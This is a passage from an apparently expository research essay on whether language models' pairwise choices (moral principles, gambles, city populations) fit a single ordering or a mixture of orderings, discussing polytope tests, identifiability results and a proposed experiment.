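There is a theoretical reason to expect a fit to find too many orderings. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) studies mixtures whose components have a slightly wrong shape. It proves that, for a broad class of such models, the probability of any particular number of components shrinks to zero as data accumulate, because the fit keeps adding components to correct the error in shape. If there is an upper limit, the fit typically ends up at it. The proof relies on conditions that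 data from pairwise choices may not meet, so it applies here only by analogy. But counts of 4.89 and 4.86 under a limit of five are what one would expect if the same thing were happening.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, showed that even when the components have the correct shape, models with the full stick-breaking prior, which has no limit on components, do not settle on the true number. This is probably a smaller problem for the effective count, because components with tiny weights barely affect it. It is also unclear whether pairwise choices contain enough information to identify more than two components. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that pairwise choices almost always contain enough information to identify two Bradley–Terry components when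 there are at least five items, but Fang and colleagues describe many related questions as open.

### Contradictions that remain with one component

Extra components are supposed to explain why the answers fail the test for a single scale. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B fails that test, with a median excess of 3.3 percentage points and an excess of at least 2.3 points in every combination of wording and order. But its component count is 1.00, which leaves less than a tenth of a percent of the weight for a second component, far too little to explain the excess.

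Eight other fits have effective counts of 1.11 or lower. In all of them except Qwen 3.6 35B on populations, the excess is between 1.1 and 7.7 points, and it is largest for OLMo on half-lives. Across the 27 model and task combinations for which Chawla and colleagues give both figures, the correlation between the effective count and the excess is only about 0.31.

Part of the mismatch may come from position bias. These excesses come from analyses that did not reduce the bias, whereas the mixture fits used answers pooled over both presentation orders. If position bias caused most of Gemma 4's failures, pooling would have removed many of them before the fit. That would favor a single ordering, and it would make the size of the excess weak evidence of how many orderings a model has.

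### Components without contexts

Each fit pooled the answers from all four wordings, with and without a role, and did not label which wording produced each answer. If Qwen 2.5 14B had one ordering as a comedian and another without a role, the mixture could find both without showing that the role was responsible. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording would test this. If each wording needed only one component, the ordering would depend on the wording, but if each still needed several, the case for switching without a visible trigger would be stronger.

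Pooling sets of answers can also make them look like a mixture of orderings when the separate sets do not. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They found that most individual sets of moral choices did not fit any mixture of orderings, but the averages over 12 sets did for four of the models.

Cross-validation does not help here, because it holds out pairs rather than contexts. It shows only that the pooled win rates for some pairs help to predict those for others. Someone forecasting a model's answer in a particular situation would find it more useful to know whether components learned from three wordings predict choices under a fourth, and whether anyone can tell in advance which component the next answer will follow.

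Chawla and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They say the components have not been independently validated, and that a more flexible model could account for features such as the order of the options. They also say the fit cannot distinguish several orderings from correlated errors, where each answer's ordering comes from a continuous range instead of a short list. If how strongly a language model protects vulnerable people varies continuously between answers, it has no fixed number of orderings, and a fit with two or three components would only divide that range into convenient pieces.

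To validate the components, they suggest examining the model's internal activations or the topics in its written reasoning. The reasoning would be easier to start with, because DeepSeek-R1 already writes it out before answering and the fits used only the final choices. A researcher could collect the answers in which DeepSeek ranks Denver above a much larger city and those in which it ranks Denver below a smaller one. If the reasoning in the first group mostly relied on Denver's fame or its metropolitan area, and in the second on a remembered population figure, the components would correspond to visible differences in how the model reached its answers.

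## Testing for any mixture of orderings at all

Every mixture of orderings, whatever their number and weights, must keep its choice probabilities within certain limits. Checking choices against these limits tests whether any mixture could fit them, without estimating any components. Fitting a mixture with up to five components cannot test this. Wasson and colleagues checked the limits and found that most sets of moral choices fit no mixture.

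### Orderings as corners of a solid

With three items, three numbers describe a chooser's behaviour: P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C). Together they mark a point in a cube. A chooser who always follows the ordering A, B, C sits at the corner (1, 1, 1), and one who always follows B, C, A sits at (0, 1, 0). Six of the cube's eight corners represent orderings, and the other two, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), represent cycles.

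A mixture is a weighted average of the six orderings' corners. Someone who ranks the items A, B, C half the time and B, C, A the other half sits midway between those two corners, at (0.5, 1, 0.5). The points that mixtures can reach form a solid called the linear ordering polytope. For three items, it is the cube with the two cyclic corners cut off, which leaves two thirds of the cube's volume.

Each slice corresponds to an inequality. The one that removes (1, 1, 0) is

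P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

This limit, called the triangle inequality, is the same as the earlier rule that the three links of a cycle add up to at most 2. The name makes sense if we count exceptions to the ranking A, B, C. An ordering that puts C above A must put B above A, or C above B, or both. So exceptions on the pair A and C can't be more common than exceptions on the other two pairs combined, just as one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together.

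*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes two academic advisors who repeatedly choose between three meeting places. The first chooses whichever place is closest to the building where she teaches that day, and her choices form Condorcet's cycle. The second picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. No mixture of orderings could produce his choices, even though they look more sensible than hers. Any ordering that ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B, and he makes each of those two choices only 10% of the time. A mixture of orderings would therefore have him pick C over A at most 20% of the time, but he does so 30% of the time.

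For up to five items, checking the triangle inequality in every triple is a complete test of whether a mixture of orderings could produce the choice probabilities. With six or more, the polytope of possible mixtures has extra faces, so probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality even though no mixture produces them.

Passing this test and passing weak stochastic transitivity are separate matters, as two examples from Wasson and colleagues show:

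| P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) | Weakly transitive? | Fits some mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | Yes |

In the first row, every ordering in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, so x would have to beat z every time. In the second row, the majorities form a cycle, but the exceptions are frequent enough that a mixture of orderings could produce that cycle.

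### The usual noise models always pass

The Thurstonian model is a mixture of orderings, even with unequal variances, so it lies inside the polytope. The Bradley–Terry model does too. Its choice probabilities are the same as those produced by adding independent random errors from a Gumbel distribution to the items' scores and picking the item with the higher total. Each draw of errors gives every item a total, and these totals put the items in order.

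The mixture Bradley–Terry model that Chawla and colleagues fitted is also inside the polytope. Its coin tosses are equivalent to using some ordering half the time and the reverse ordering the other half, which gives every pair a probability of ½. The rest of the model averages Bradley–Terry components, which are inside the polytope, and any average of points inside the polytope is also inside it.

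A failure therefore counts against both a single ordering with these kinds of noise and a mixture of orderings, while a pass is compatible with either. A failure could come from noise that belongs to particular pairs rather than to items, such as a position bias or some pairs being harder to compare, or from a rule like Tversky's, in which the pair determines what the chooser compares.

The test is also more lenient than strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose x beats y 80% of the time, y beats z 80% of the time and x beats z 65% of the time. Strong transitivity requires x to beat z at least 80% of the time, so it fails by 15 percentage points. The triangle inequality still holds, because z beats x 35% of the time, which is less than the sum of the other two reversal rates (20% + 20%). Chawla and colleagues' evidence against a single scale therefore leaves open whether their models' choices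 lie inside the polytope.

### Seven moral principles and 5,040 orderings

Wasson and colleagues took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The principles are physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they used six one-sentence descriptions of violations, arranged in six blocks from most to least severe. The most severe block includes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

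Each prompt gave two violations from the same block and asked which was morally worse, with "1" or "2" as the only permitted answers. The researchers recorded the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, which removes the sampling noise that comes with collecting repeated answers. Seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers kept the two presentation orders separate, so five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities.

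To test a set of seven items, they listed all 5,040 orderings and wrote each as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each of the 21 pairs. They then used a linear program to search for nonnegative weights on the orderings that added up to 1 and reproduced the probabilities for all 21 pairs. If no such weights exist, no mixture of orderings fits.

The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed. The strict version of the single ranking requires the higher-ranked item in each pair to win with at least 90% probability.

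| Model | Single majority ranking | Strict version | Any mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Chance would produce far fewer than the 36 sets with a single majority ranking. If all 21 probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1, only 0.24% of sets would have one.

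In the block-by-block results, all 13 sets that fit a mixture also have a single majority ranking. The majority choices in each of the other 24 sets contain at least one cycle. Condorcet's example shows that a mixture of consistent orderings can produce such a cycle, but no mixture exactly fits any of these 24 sets.

That leaves 23 sets that have a single majority ranking but whose exceptions to that ranking can't be reproduced by any mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when a model's choices are transitive, one ranking usually describes them better than several. That is a fair reading of the counts, but the single-ranking test is also lenient, because it lets the model contradict the ranking on any pair up to half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues consider a theory unsatisfying if it needs error rates that high.

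### Near misses

A chooser who tosses a coin for every pair passes the mixture test, but one who is almost perfectly consistent can fail it. Suppose x beats y 99% of the time, y beats z 99% and x beats z 97%. Then z beats x 3% of the time, which is more than the 2% total for z beating y and y beating x, so no mixture of orderings fits. Yet a chooser who always followed the ordering x, y, z would match all three percentages to within 3 points.

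Such a small failure would be easy to miss with repeated answers instead of exact probabilities, because the 1-point excess would reach two standard errors only with roughly 2,000 answers per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for sampling noise when they reanalysed 107 sets of choices from groups of people and other animals. Twelve sets lay outside the polytope, but only four by a statistically significant amount, about as many as chance would produce. The pass rate for language models is much lower, but the two rates aren't comparable, because Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities and counted small departures as failures. Their description of the method doesn't give the numerical tolerance.

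Some of their failures must be small. At least three of the eight sets that pass the strict single-ranking test fail the mixture test. In those sets, a chooser who always followed the majority ranking would match every probability to within 10 points, so it would be odd to call the choices unstructured.

The result also depends on the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of each choice, which turns 99%, 99% and 97% into about 91%, 91% and 85%. The exceptions become 9%, 9% and 15%, so the set now passes, although the ranking is the same and the choices are only less decisive.

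Counting cycles wouldn't fix this, because the count can be a poor guide to how far a set of choices is from an ordering. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 shapes, numbered 0 to 101, from high to low but reverses one choice. Reversing the choice between shapes 0 and 2 creates one cycle, while reversing the choice between shapes 0 and 101 creates 100. In both cases, changing one choice would restore the ordering.

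A better measure is the distance to the polytope. The linear program can find the mixture whose probabilities come closest and report the largest remaining gap, instead of testing for an exact match. A gap of half a percentage point would hardly affect forecasts of the model's answers, but a gap of 20 points would show that the mixture misses something. Wasson and colleagues report no distances, but they have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so other researchers could calculate them.

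### When position decides the ranking

Swapping the order of the two violations in every prompt changed the ranking of the principles or the triples that formed cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. The swap changed whether the set had a single majority ranking in eight combinations, and whether it fitted a mixture in five. Only two combinations, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same complete ranking in both orders.

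Some of these changes are trivial, such as two neighbouring principles trading places, but others nearly reverse the ranking. In the fifth block, Gemini's ranking from worst violation to mildest was physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty. After the swap it was loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care, a rank correlation of −0.96. A strong position bias would have this effect if one fixed list of principles determined which violation came first in each prompt, because the ranking would then mostly reflect each principle's place on that list.

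Position bias can also push a model with one ordering outside the polytope. Suppose items X, Y and Z have scores of 0, 2 and 4 on the log-odds scale, and the first position adds 3. If X always comes before Y and Z, and Y before Z, the model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 73% of the time. The three probabilities add up to 2.19, above the limit of 2. If the prompts use the opposite order, the same model picks Z over Y and Y over X more than 99% of the time and passes the test.

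The bias can also produce false passes. If the prompts follow a fixed list, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfect ranking and pass all three tests. Grok's three mixture passes all come from the swapped order. In each, physical care ranks last or second to last, although it ranks first in Grok's average across all 12 sets. These passes may be weak evidence of what Grok considers morally worse.

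But position probably doesn't explain everything. In the second block, the majority choices of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each form a cycle among the same three violations: a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. Each cycle apparently runs in the same direction in both presentation orders, so it is more likely to come from how the models compare these particular violations than from position.

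### Why averaging can create a pass

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. Only Llama 4 still failed. The averaged rankings of the four passing models are very similar. All put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study of the same principles.

The polytope is convex, so a straight line between any two points inside it stays inside, and the average of sets that pass the mixture test always passes too. But a line between two points outside the polytope can cross it, so sets that fail the test can also average to a pass. In the simplest case, one set sits at the cyclic corner (1, 1, 0) and another at the opposite cycle, (0, 0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), fits a mixture perfectly. Gemini is the clearest real example, since it failed the test in all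 12 sets and passed it on their average.

Weak transitivity has no such one-way rule, so averaging can also turn rankings into a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give the example of (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0) for the pairs xy, yz and xz. Each set gives a clear majority ranking, but their average, (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), produces a cycle.

They call the averaged result an aggregation artifact and say that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. The second claim is slightly too strong, because in their results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth block.

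They also averaged over both blocks and presentation orders, which should be treated separately. Averaging over blocks mixes answers about different events. A model might reasonably find one breach of loyalty worse than a particular insult and another breach milder, and the average would then describe neither comparison. Averaging over the two presentation orders is a standard correction for position bias. In the example with X, Y and Z, it lowers the sum for the cycle from 2.19 to 1.60, well inside the limit. Averaging only over the two orders would leave 30 sets, one for each model and block. If most passed, position bias would be the likely cause of the original failures, but if most still failed badly, that would be strong evidence against mixtures.

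### Gambles give the opposite result

Earlier evidence had looked much better for mixtures. Song and colleagues gave Tversky-style gambles to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For each of 300 combinations of language model, set of gambles and wording, they compared two transitive models of choice, a mixture of orderings and weak transitivity, with one that allowed any choice probabilities. They found substantial evidence against a mixture in only ten combinations and against weak transitivity in one. Seven of these 11 failures came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all 11 came from versions that Meta had trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations.

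The mixture was the best of the three models in most combinations, but this isn't good evidence that the Llama models switch between orderings. The comparison used Bayes factors, which favor models that predict the data while allowing fewer possibilities. With five gambles, 12% of all possible sets of probabilities satisfy weak transitivity and 5% fit a mixture. The Bayes factor over the unrestricted model can therefore reach about 20 for a mixture, but only about 8 for weak transitivity. Choices from a single Bradley–Terry model could produce the same preference for the mixture, because they also fit a mixture.

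In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) extended the experiment to 20 models and read the choice probabilities directly. After they averaged the probabilities across the two presentation orders, about 89% of the sets fitted a mixture of orderings and 74% had a single majority ranking. By contrast, the moral principles had passed the test for a single ranking far more often than the test for a mixture.

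Models probably pass the mixture test largely because they are indecisive. Only two models, both instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, ever passed a strict test with a 90% threshold. Probabilities near 50% lie close to the centre of the polytope, where passing is easy, but small changes there can reverse a majority and create a cycle. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the average number of mixture passes from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30, which Song and colleagues attribute to probabilities moving towards 50%. Models without instruction training passed the mixture test more often than the others (28.5 against 24.9 out of 30) but had a single majority ranking less often (19.9 against 24.4).

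The design also made passing easier, because five gambles impose fewer constraints than seven principles and averaging the two presentation orders reduces position bias. Passes on the strict test were much more common before that averaging, as one would expect if many of the firm choices were based on position.

Even a mixture of orderings did not describe every model. Gemma 3 27B passed the mixture test only five or six times out of 30 at each temperature. In a separate experiment on 12 of the models, the researchers added a record of the model's last ten choices to each prompt. Mixture passes fell from an average of 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30, and single-ranking passes from 22.7 to 11.1, although the record might have helped the models stay consistent.

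### How a mixture can predict better and still not fit

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of orderings often predict a model's choices better than a single Bradley–Terry list does. Wasson and colleagues found that most sets of choices don't fit any mixture of orderings. The findings are compatible, partly because the studies asked different questions.

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
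|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Items in each set | 50 | 7 |
| Choice probabilities | Estimated from repeated answers | Read from the first piece of text |
| Reasoning before the answer | In some models | In none |
| Averaging before the mixture analysis | Four wordings and both orders | None in the main analysis |
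| What a mixture had to do | Predict better than one list of scores | Match every probability |

One model can predict choices better than another even if both are wrong. Every Bradley–Terry model is also a mixture of orderings, so if a set of choices lies outside the polytope, the closest mixture is at least as close as the closest Bradley–Terry model and usually closer. That mixture may well predict new pairs better for the same reason. So the gain in held-out prediction doesn't show that any mixture fits.

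Averaging over wordings and orders may also have helped Chawla and colleagues' mixtures fit. Even if each separate set of answers lay outside the polytope, their average could lie inside it, as happened with Gemini's 12 sets. Chawla and colleagues found that the choices within each fixed wording and order violated both strong transitivity and a rule that Bradley–Terry models must obey, but they did not test whether any mixture could fit those choices. The violations are consistent with what Wasson and colleagues found in fixed conditions, though position bias could have contributed in both studies.

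Whether a model reasons before answering may matter more than either of these differences. When a model answers at once, the network computes one probability from the prompt, and the program then randomly draws an answer. No earlier step is random, so the model can't draw an ordering first, and a mixture can summarise the probabilities but can't literally describe switching. A model that reasons first produces a long stretch of randomly drawn text, and an early sentence about, say, protecting the vulnerable could steer the rest of the reply. The failures Wasson and colleagues report are therefore little evidence about whether a model switches orderings while it reasons, and the researchers themselves call the effect of reasoning an open question.

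The two sets of models don't overlap either, so some of the disagreement could reflect differences between models. Applying the same test to both sets of data would be more informative than comparing the published results. Fifty items have too many orderings to list, but the triangle inequality can be checked on three items at a time. For each of Chawla and colleagues' models, a researcher could keep the wording fixed, average the two presentation orders and check all 19,600 triples. Because the choice probabilities are estimated from repeated answers, some triples will violate the inequality by chance, so the researcher would also need to simulate answers from the fitted mixture and count how often they violate it. More large violations in the real answers than in the simulated ones would rule out every mixture of orderings for that wording, including mixtures with more than five components.

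## Why pairwise choices alone cannot settle the question

Even if a model's choices satisfied every triangle inequality, they would not show that it switches between orderings, because different processes can produce the same choice probabilities. Suppose a model follows the ordering A, B, C in half of its answers and the reverse, C, B, A, in the other half. It picks A over B, B over C and A over C half the time each. A model with no preferences that answers every question at random would produce the same probabilities. Repeating the questions would estimate those probabilities more precisely but would not distinguish the two models.

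The two models differ in which answers occur together. If the ordering stays fixed while a researcher asks about all three pairs, the switching model can produce only two of the eight possible patterns of answers. The coin-tossing model can produce all eight, including the two cycles. Asking for the best of the three items also distinguishes the two models.

| What the researcher asks | Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | A coin toss or random pick each time |
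|---|---|---|
| Each pair on its own | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| All three pairs while the ordering stays fixed | Two patterns, 50% each | Eight patterns, 12.5% each |
| The best of A, B and C | A 50%, C 50%, B never | A, B and C a third each |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a more general result about annotators who must choose between two options. Suppose 70% of the answers are for A. At least three situations fit:

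- Every annotator picks A with a probability of 70%.
- Seventy percent of annotators always pick A, and the others always pick B.
- Forty percent always pick A, and the others have no preference and toss a coin.

If each annotator answers anonymously and only once, no amount of data can distinguish these situations. For a language model, the equivalent of an annotator is whatever stays fixed across several answers, such as a role, a conversation or a passage of reasoning.

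### Any set of pairwise choices fits two orderings

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study choosers who have several orderings and may use a different one for each menu. A set of orderings explains the choices if the item chosen from each menu ranks first on that menu in at least one ordering. Every set of choices has such an explanation, so they look for the smallest number of orderings needed.

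If every menu has two items, any ordering of the items and its reverse are together enough to explain every choice. For any pair x and y, one ordering ranks x higher and the other ranks y higher, so one of them matches whichever item the chooser picks. For example, fifty items allow 2^1,225 patterns of pairwise choice, and alphabetical order and its reverse can together explain any of them.

Alphabetical order and its reverse can also reproduce any set of choice probabilities if their weights can change from pair to pair. If a model picks x over y 63% of the time, we can say it uses the ordering that ranks x higher in 63% of its answers about that pair. If the weights were fixed at 63% and 37%, these two orderings would explain very little, because every choice probability would have to be one of those two numbers. A mixture of orderings with fixed weights can therefore fail a test, as it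 did in most of the sets that Wasson and colleagues checked. The bare claim that a model has several orderings is untestable until someone states a rule for when each one applies.

That rule also has to depend on something other than the pair. Tversky's employer switches between two orderings, but the pair of applicants determines which one applies, so the employer has no stable ordering.

Larger menus make the number of orderings more informative. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain choices from every possible menu drawn from N items, and that the share of choice patterns needing fewer approaches zero as N grows. We would therefore learn a good deal from finding that two or three orderings are enough when N is large. But the smallest number of orderings can be misleading. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule,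 but explaining his choices from every possible selection of 50 wines would take six orderings. If he saw only two wines at a time, he would always take the more expensive one and appear to have a single ordering.

Kalai and colleagues also discuss a customer who prefers chicken to steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are on the menu too. Two orderings explain this, and the explanation is convincing largely because the rule for switching between them is simple. The customer takes frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen, and orders steak only when they are on the menu. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting orderings is crude, and call for research on "structured" explanations.

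A chooser could also use all its orderings for every choice. Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament, but the mixture they fit uses only one ordering for each answer. In Makhijani and Ugander's proposed model, several score lists vote on every choice, and three lists can reproduce any choice probabilities among three items. If Condorcet's three orderings voted on each question, the language model's answers would form the full cycle every time, not just when pooled.

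### What one ranking of pooled answers measures

Researchers who fit a single ranking usually pool answers without knowing which ordering produced each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) call this missing information hidden context. Examples are an annotator's identity or the standard the annotator had in mind. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks the items by average win rate (Borda count).

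When every pair has the same number of answers, ranking items by their best-fitting scores gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. This is because each item's predicted number of wins at those scores equals its actual number, and items with higher scores have more predicted wins.

A ranking inferred from pairwise choices may be one the model never uses. Suppose the model follows the order A, B, C in 60% of its answers and B, C, A in 40%.

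| Item | Win rates against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The fitted ranking is B, A, C, which matches neither of the two orderings. It puts B first although A wins a majority against both other items. If the researcher drops C from the list, A moves ahead of B. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model and asked mostly about close pairs, so the theorem applies only loosely to their utilities. But the example shows why a fitted utility function is poor evidence that the language model has the ranking the function describes.

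### How much 1,225 probabilities can reveal

Chawla and colleagues try to recover the separate orderings from pooled answers. Their likelihood, which measures how well a mixture fits, depends only on how often each item beat each other item. For 50 items, this gives 1,225 choice probabilities from which to estimate 254 parameters. There are so few parameters only because the method assumes that each component's choices follow a logistic curve. Without that assumption, a mixture could put any weights on the 50! possible orderings, and many sets of weights would give the same 1,225 probabilities.

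*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four items. One model follows the ordering A, B, C, D half the time and B, A, D, C the other half. Another does the same with A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Both models always choose A and B over C and D, and split evenly between A and B and between C and D. A single ordering with A and B tied, and C and D tied, would produce the same pairwise results. Even complete rankings of any three items would not distinguish the two models. They differ only in whether the ordering that puts A above B also puts C above D or D above C. To see this, a researcher needs both comparisons from the same ordering.

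The logistic assumption settles such cases by treating departures from the curve as evidence. Suppose a model picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73%. In one Bradley–Terry component the log-odds add up, so A should beat C 88% of the time. If the observed rate is 84%, at least three explanations fit all three figures:

- The model follows a noisy ordering A, B, C in 88% of its answers and the exact reverse in 12%.
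- It has only the ordering A, B, C, but tosses a coin 24% of the time.
- It has one ordering and never tosses a coin, but its errors are occasionally much larger than a logistic curve allows (a Cauchy distribution gives 84%).

For any number of items, tossing a coin with probability α has exactly the same effect on every choice probability as following the reversed scores with probability α/2. In Chawla and colleagues' model, a single component that tosses a coin 20% of the time gives the same predictions as two opposite components with weights of 90% and 10% and no coin tosses. The effective component count is 1.00 in the first description and 1.38 in the second. Both fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the prior, which favours fewer components. When a fit gives a count of 1.00, some of the choices it attributes to coin tosses could therefore come from an opposite ordering.

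A mixture is identifiable if only one set of weights and scores fits the exact probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that mixtures of two Bradley–Terry components are identifiable with at least five items, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. One exception is an equal mixture of an ordering and its exact reverse. Four items give six probabilities for seven unknowns (three score differences in each component and one weight), while five items give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. The proof does not cover larger mixtures or the coin tosses that Chawla and colleagues added.

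In simulations, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on rankings from two, three or four groups with different preferences, then had it assign new rankings to those groups. When each ranking contained only two items, the assignments were no better than guessing for three or four groups, but longer rankings solved the problem. This result doesn't show that Chawla and colleagues' estimates are wrong, because assigning a single answer to a group is harder than estimating components from thousands of answers about the same 50 items.

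Complete rankings carry much more information than separate pairwise choices because all the comparisons in a ranking come from the same ordering. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by drawing the top item, then the next from those that remain, and so on. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove that a mixture of k components is not identifiable when there are 2k − 1 items or fewer. An earlier study had found four voting blocs in Irish voters' rankings of five candidates, and Zhao and colleagues warn that other sets of blocs might fit just as well. Complete rankings of 12 items are almost always enough to identify five components, and in principle up to 120.

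### Answers that come from the same ordering

Experiments on people show how much linking each person's answers can add. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) asked whether people's choices between gambles fit the values they put on the gambles. For 323 earlier experiments, they had only the overall percentages, and they could statistically reject stable preferences plus noise in 20% of them. Another 424 experiments recorded each person's choices and valuations. Using only the overall percentages from this second set, they rejected stable preferences plus noise in 12% of the experiments. When they linked each person's answers in the same set, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the 84 groups they formed. The linked test assumes normal distributions, which may account for some of those rejections.

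Repeating a question within a session separates error from a real change of preference. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues built true-and-error models on this idea. A person has one true preference for each pair during a session, and each answer departs from it with some probability e below one half. If p is the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers A to B, two answers in one session come out as follows:

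P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(one answer of each kind) = 2e(1 − e)

The second equation gives e, and the first then gives p. With p at 50% and e at 10%, a session produces A twice 41% of the time, B twice 41% and one of each 18%. Coin tosses would give 25%, 25% and 50%. If researchers ask twice about all three pairs in a triple, they can estimate how common each of the eight true patterns is, including the two cycles, and so tell whether cycles remain after removing errors.

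Saravanan and colleagues reach a similar measure without assuming a fixed error rate. If annotators have different preferences, two answers from different annotators disagree more often than two answers from the same annotator. The size of this gap measures the lasting differences between annotators. The gap does not reveal indifference hidden by forced choices, so they add an option to abstain. In their simulations, ordinary forced choices did little better than chance at separating noise, lasting disagreement and hidden indifference. They separated all three reliably by adding, for each question, up to 64 repeated pairs of answers and 64 answers with the option to abstain.

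Other kinds of data help under particular assumptions. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) uses several choices by the same person to identify hidden types of chooser and how they pick among options they cannot rank. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that menus of two and three items together reveal the full ranking in its model of choice. But a third item may change how the chooser sees the other two, as the frog's legs did, so larger menus cannot replace linked answers.

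Asking how strongly a model prefers one item to another can also help. Dhawan, Mao and Pananjady (2023), in *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences*, study a list of scores mixed with its exact reverse, where each comparison returns a noisy score difference instead of a winner. A large gap in either direction then looks different from no gap, so the mixture no longer resembles coin tossing. Finding the scores can still be difficult. With 50 items and 1,000 comparisons, the standard fitting algorithm worked when started near the true scores but generally failed when started at random.

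### A study that could separate the explanations

Repeated questions are harder to use with a language model than with a person, because the model can read its earlier answers in the conversation and repeat them. But researchers can copy a conversation with a model and ask a different question in each copy, which they cannot do with a person. The answers then share everything up to the copying point without influencing one another. The shared part must include some randomly drawn text that could select an ordering.

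A study could use ten items, including several that a pilot experiment ranked close together, and five contexts.

1. In each context, have the model write 200 short openings about how it would approach choices of this kind, without showing it the items.
2. Copy each opening and ask one question per copy. Cover all 45 pairs in both presentation orders, twice each, with new option labels every time.
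3. In one more copy of each opening, ask for a complete ranking of the ten items. In others, repeat some of the pairs with "no preference" as a permitted answer.
4. Write new wordings for each context, and set their answers aside to test predictions.

Step 2 needs 180,000 answers, about as many as Mazeika and colleagues collected for each model. The table gives the outcome each explanation predicts after averaging over the two presentation orders.

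| Explanation | Agreement between repeats of a pair | Cycles after removing errors | Best forecast for a new wording of a known context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering plus random error | The same whether or not the repeats share an opening | None | One ranking for all contexts |
| Orderings tied to contexts | The same within a context, whether or not the repeats share an opening | None within a context | The ranking of that context |
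| Orderings with no visible trigger | Higher when the repeats share an opening | None within an opening | A mixture, improved by a few answers from the same opening |
| No stable ordering | The same whether or not the repeats share an opening | The same cycles recur | A rule based on the attributes of both items |

Higher agreement within an opening would not establish several orderings, because an opening might only raise the model's score for one item, as with DeepSeek-R1 14B if its estimate of Denver's population varied. The four-item example suggests checking this by comparing answers about pairs that have no item in common. The answers about A and B and about C and D will usually be correlated if the opening selects a whole ordering, but unrelated if it shifts each item's score independently. The complete rankings from step 3 would then show whether the openings fall into a few groups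 or spread over a continuous range.

The openings could also create the effect they are meant to detect, because a model that has just stated a principle may stick to it. Researchers can check for this by asking the same questions without an opening. If the choice probabilities then differ from the average over all openings, the openings have changed the model's behaviour. A negative result would not rule out several orderings, because a model might select one only after it sees the two options, while reasoning about them. Researchers would then have to look for the ordering in the model's reasoning.

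## Whether rewording or reordering a question changes the ordering

Frames are the simplest contexts to vary. They change the order of the options, their labels, or the wording of the question without changing its meaning, so they should make no difference to the answer. Changing the frame often does change language models' answers, but researchers can't tell what happened to the ordering just by counting the changed answers. The new frame may add a constant bias, such as a pull towards the first option, which a researcher can estimate and subtract. It may produce a different ordering that returns whenever someone uses that frame again. Or the answers may already have been unstable, and would have changed just as often if the researcher had repeated the original question.

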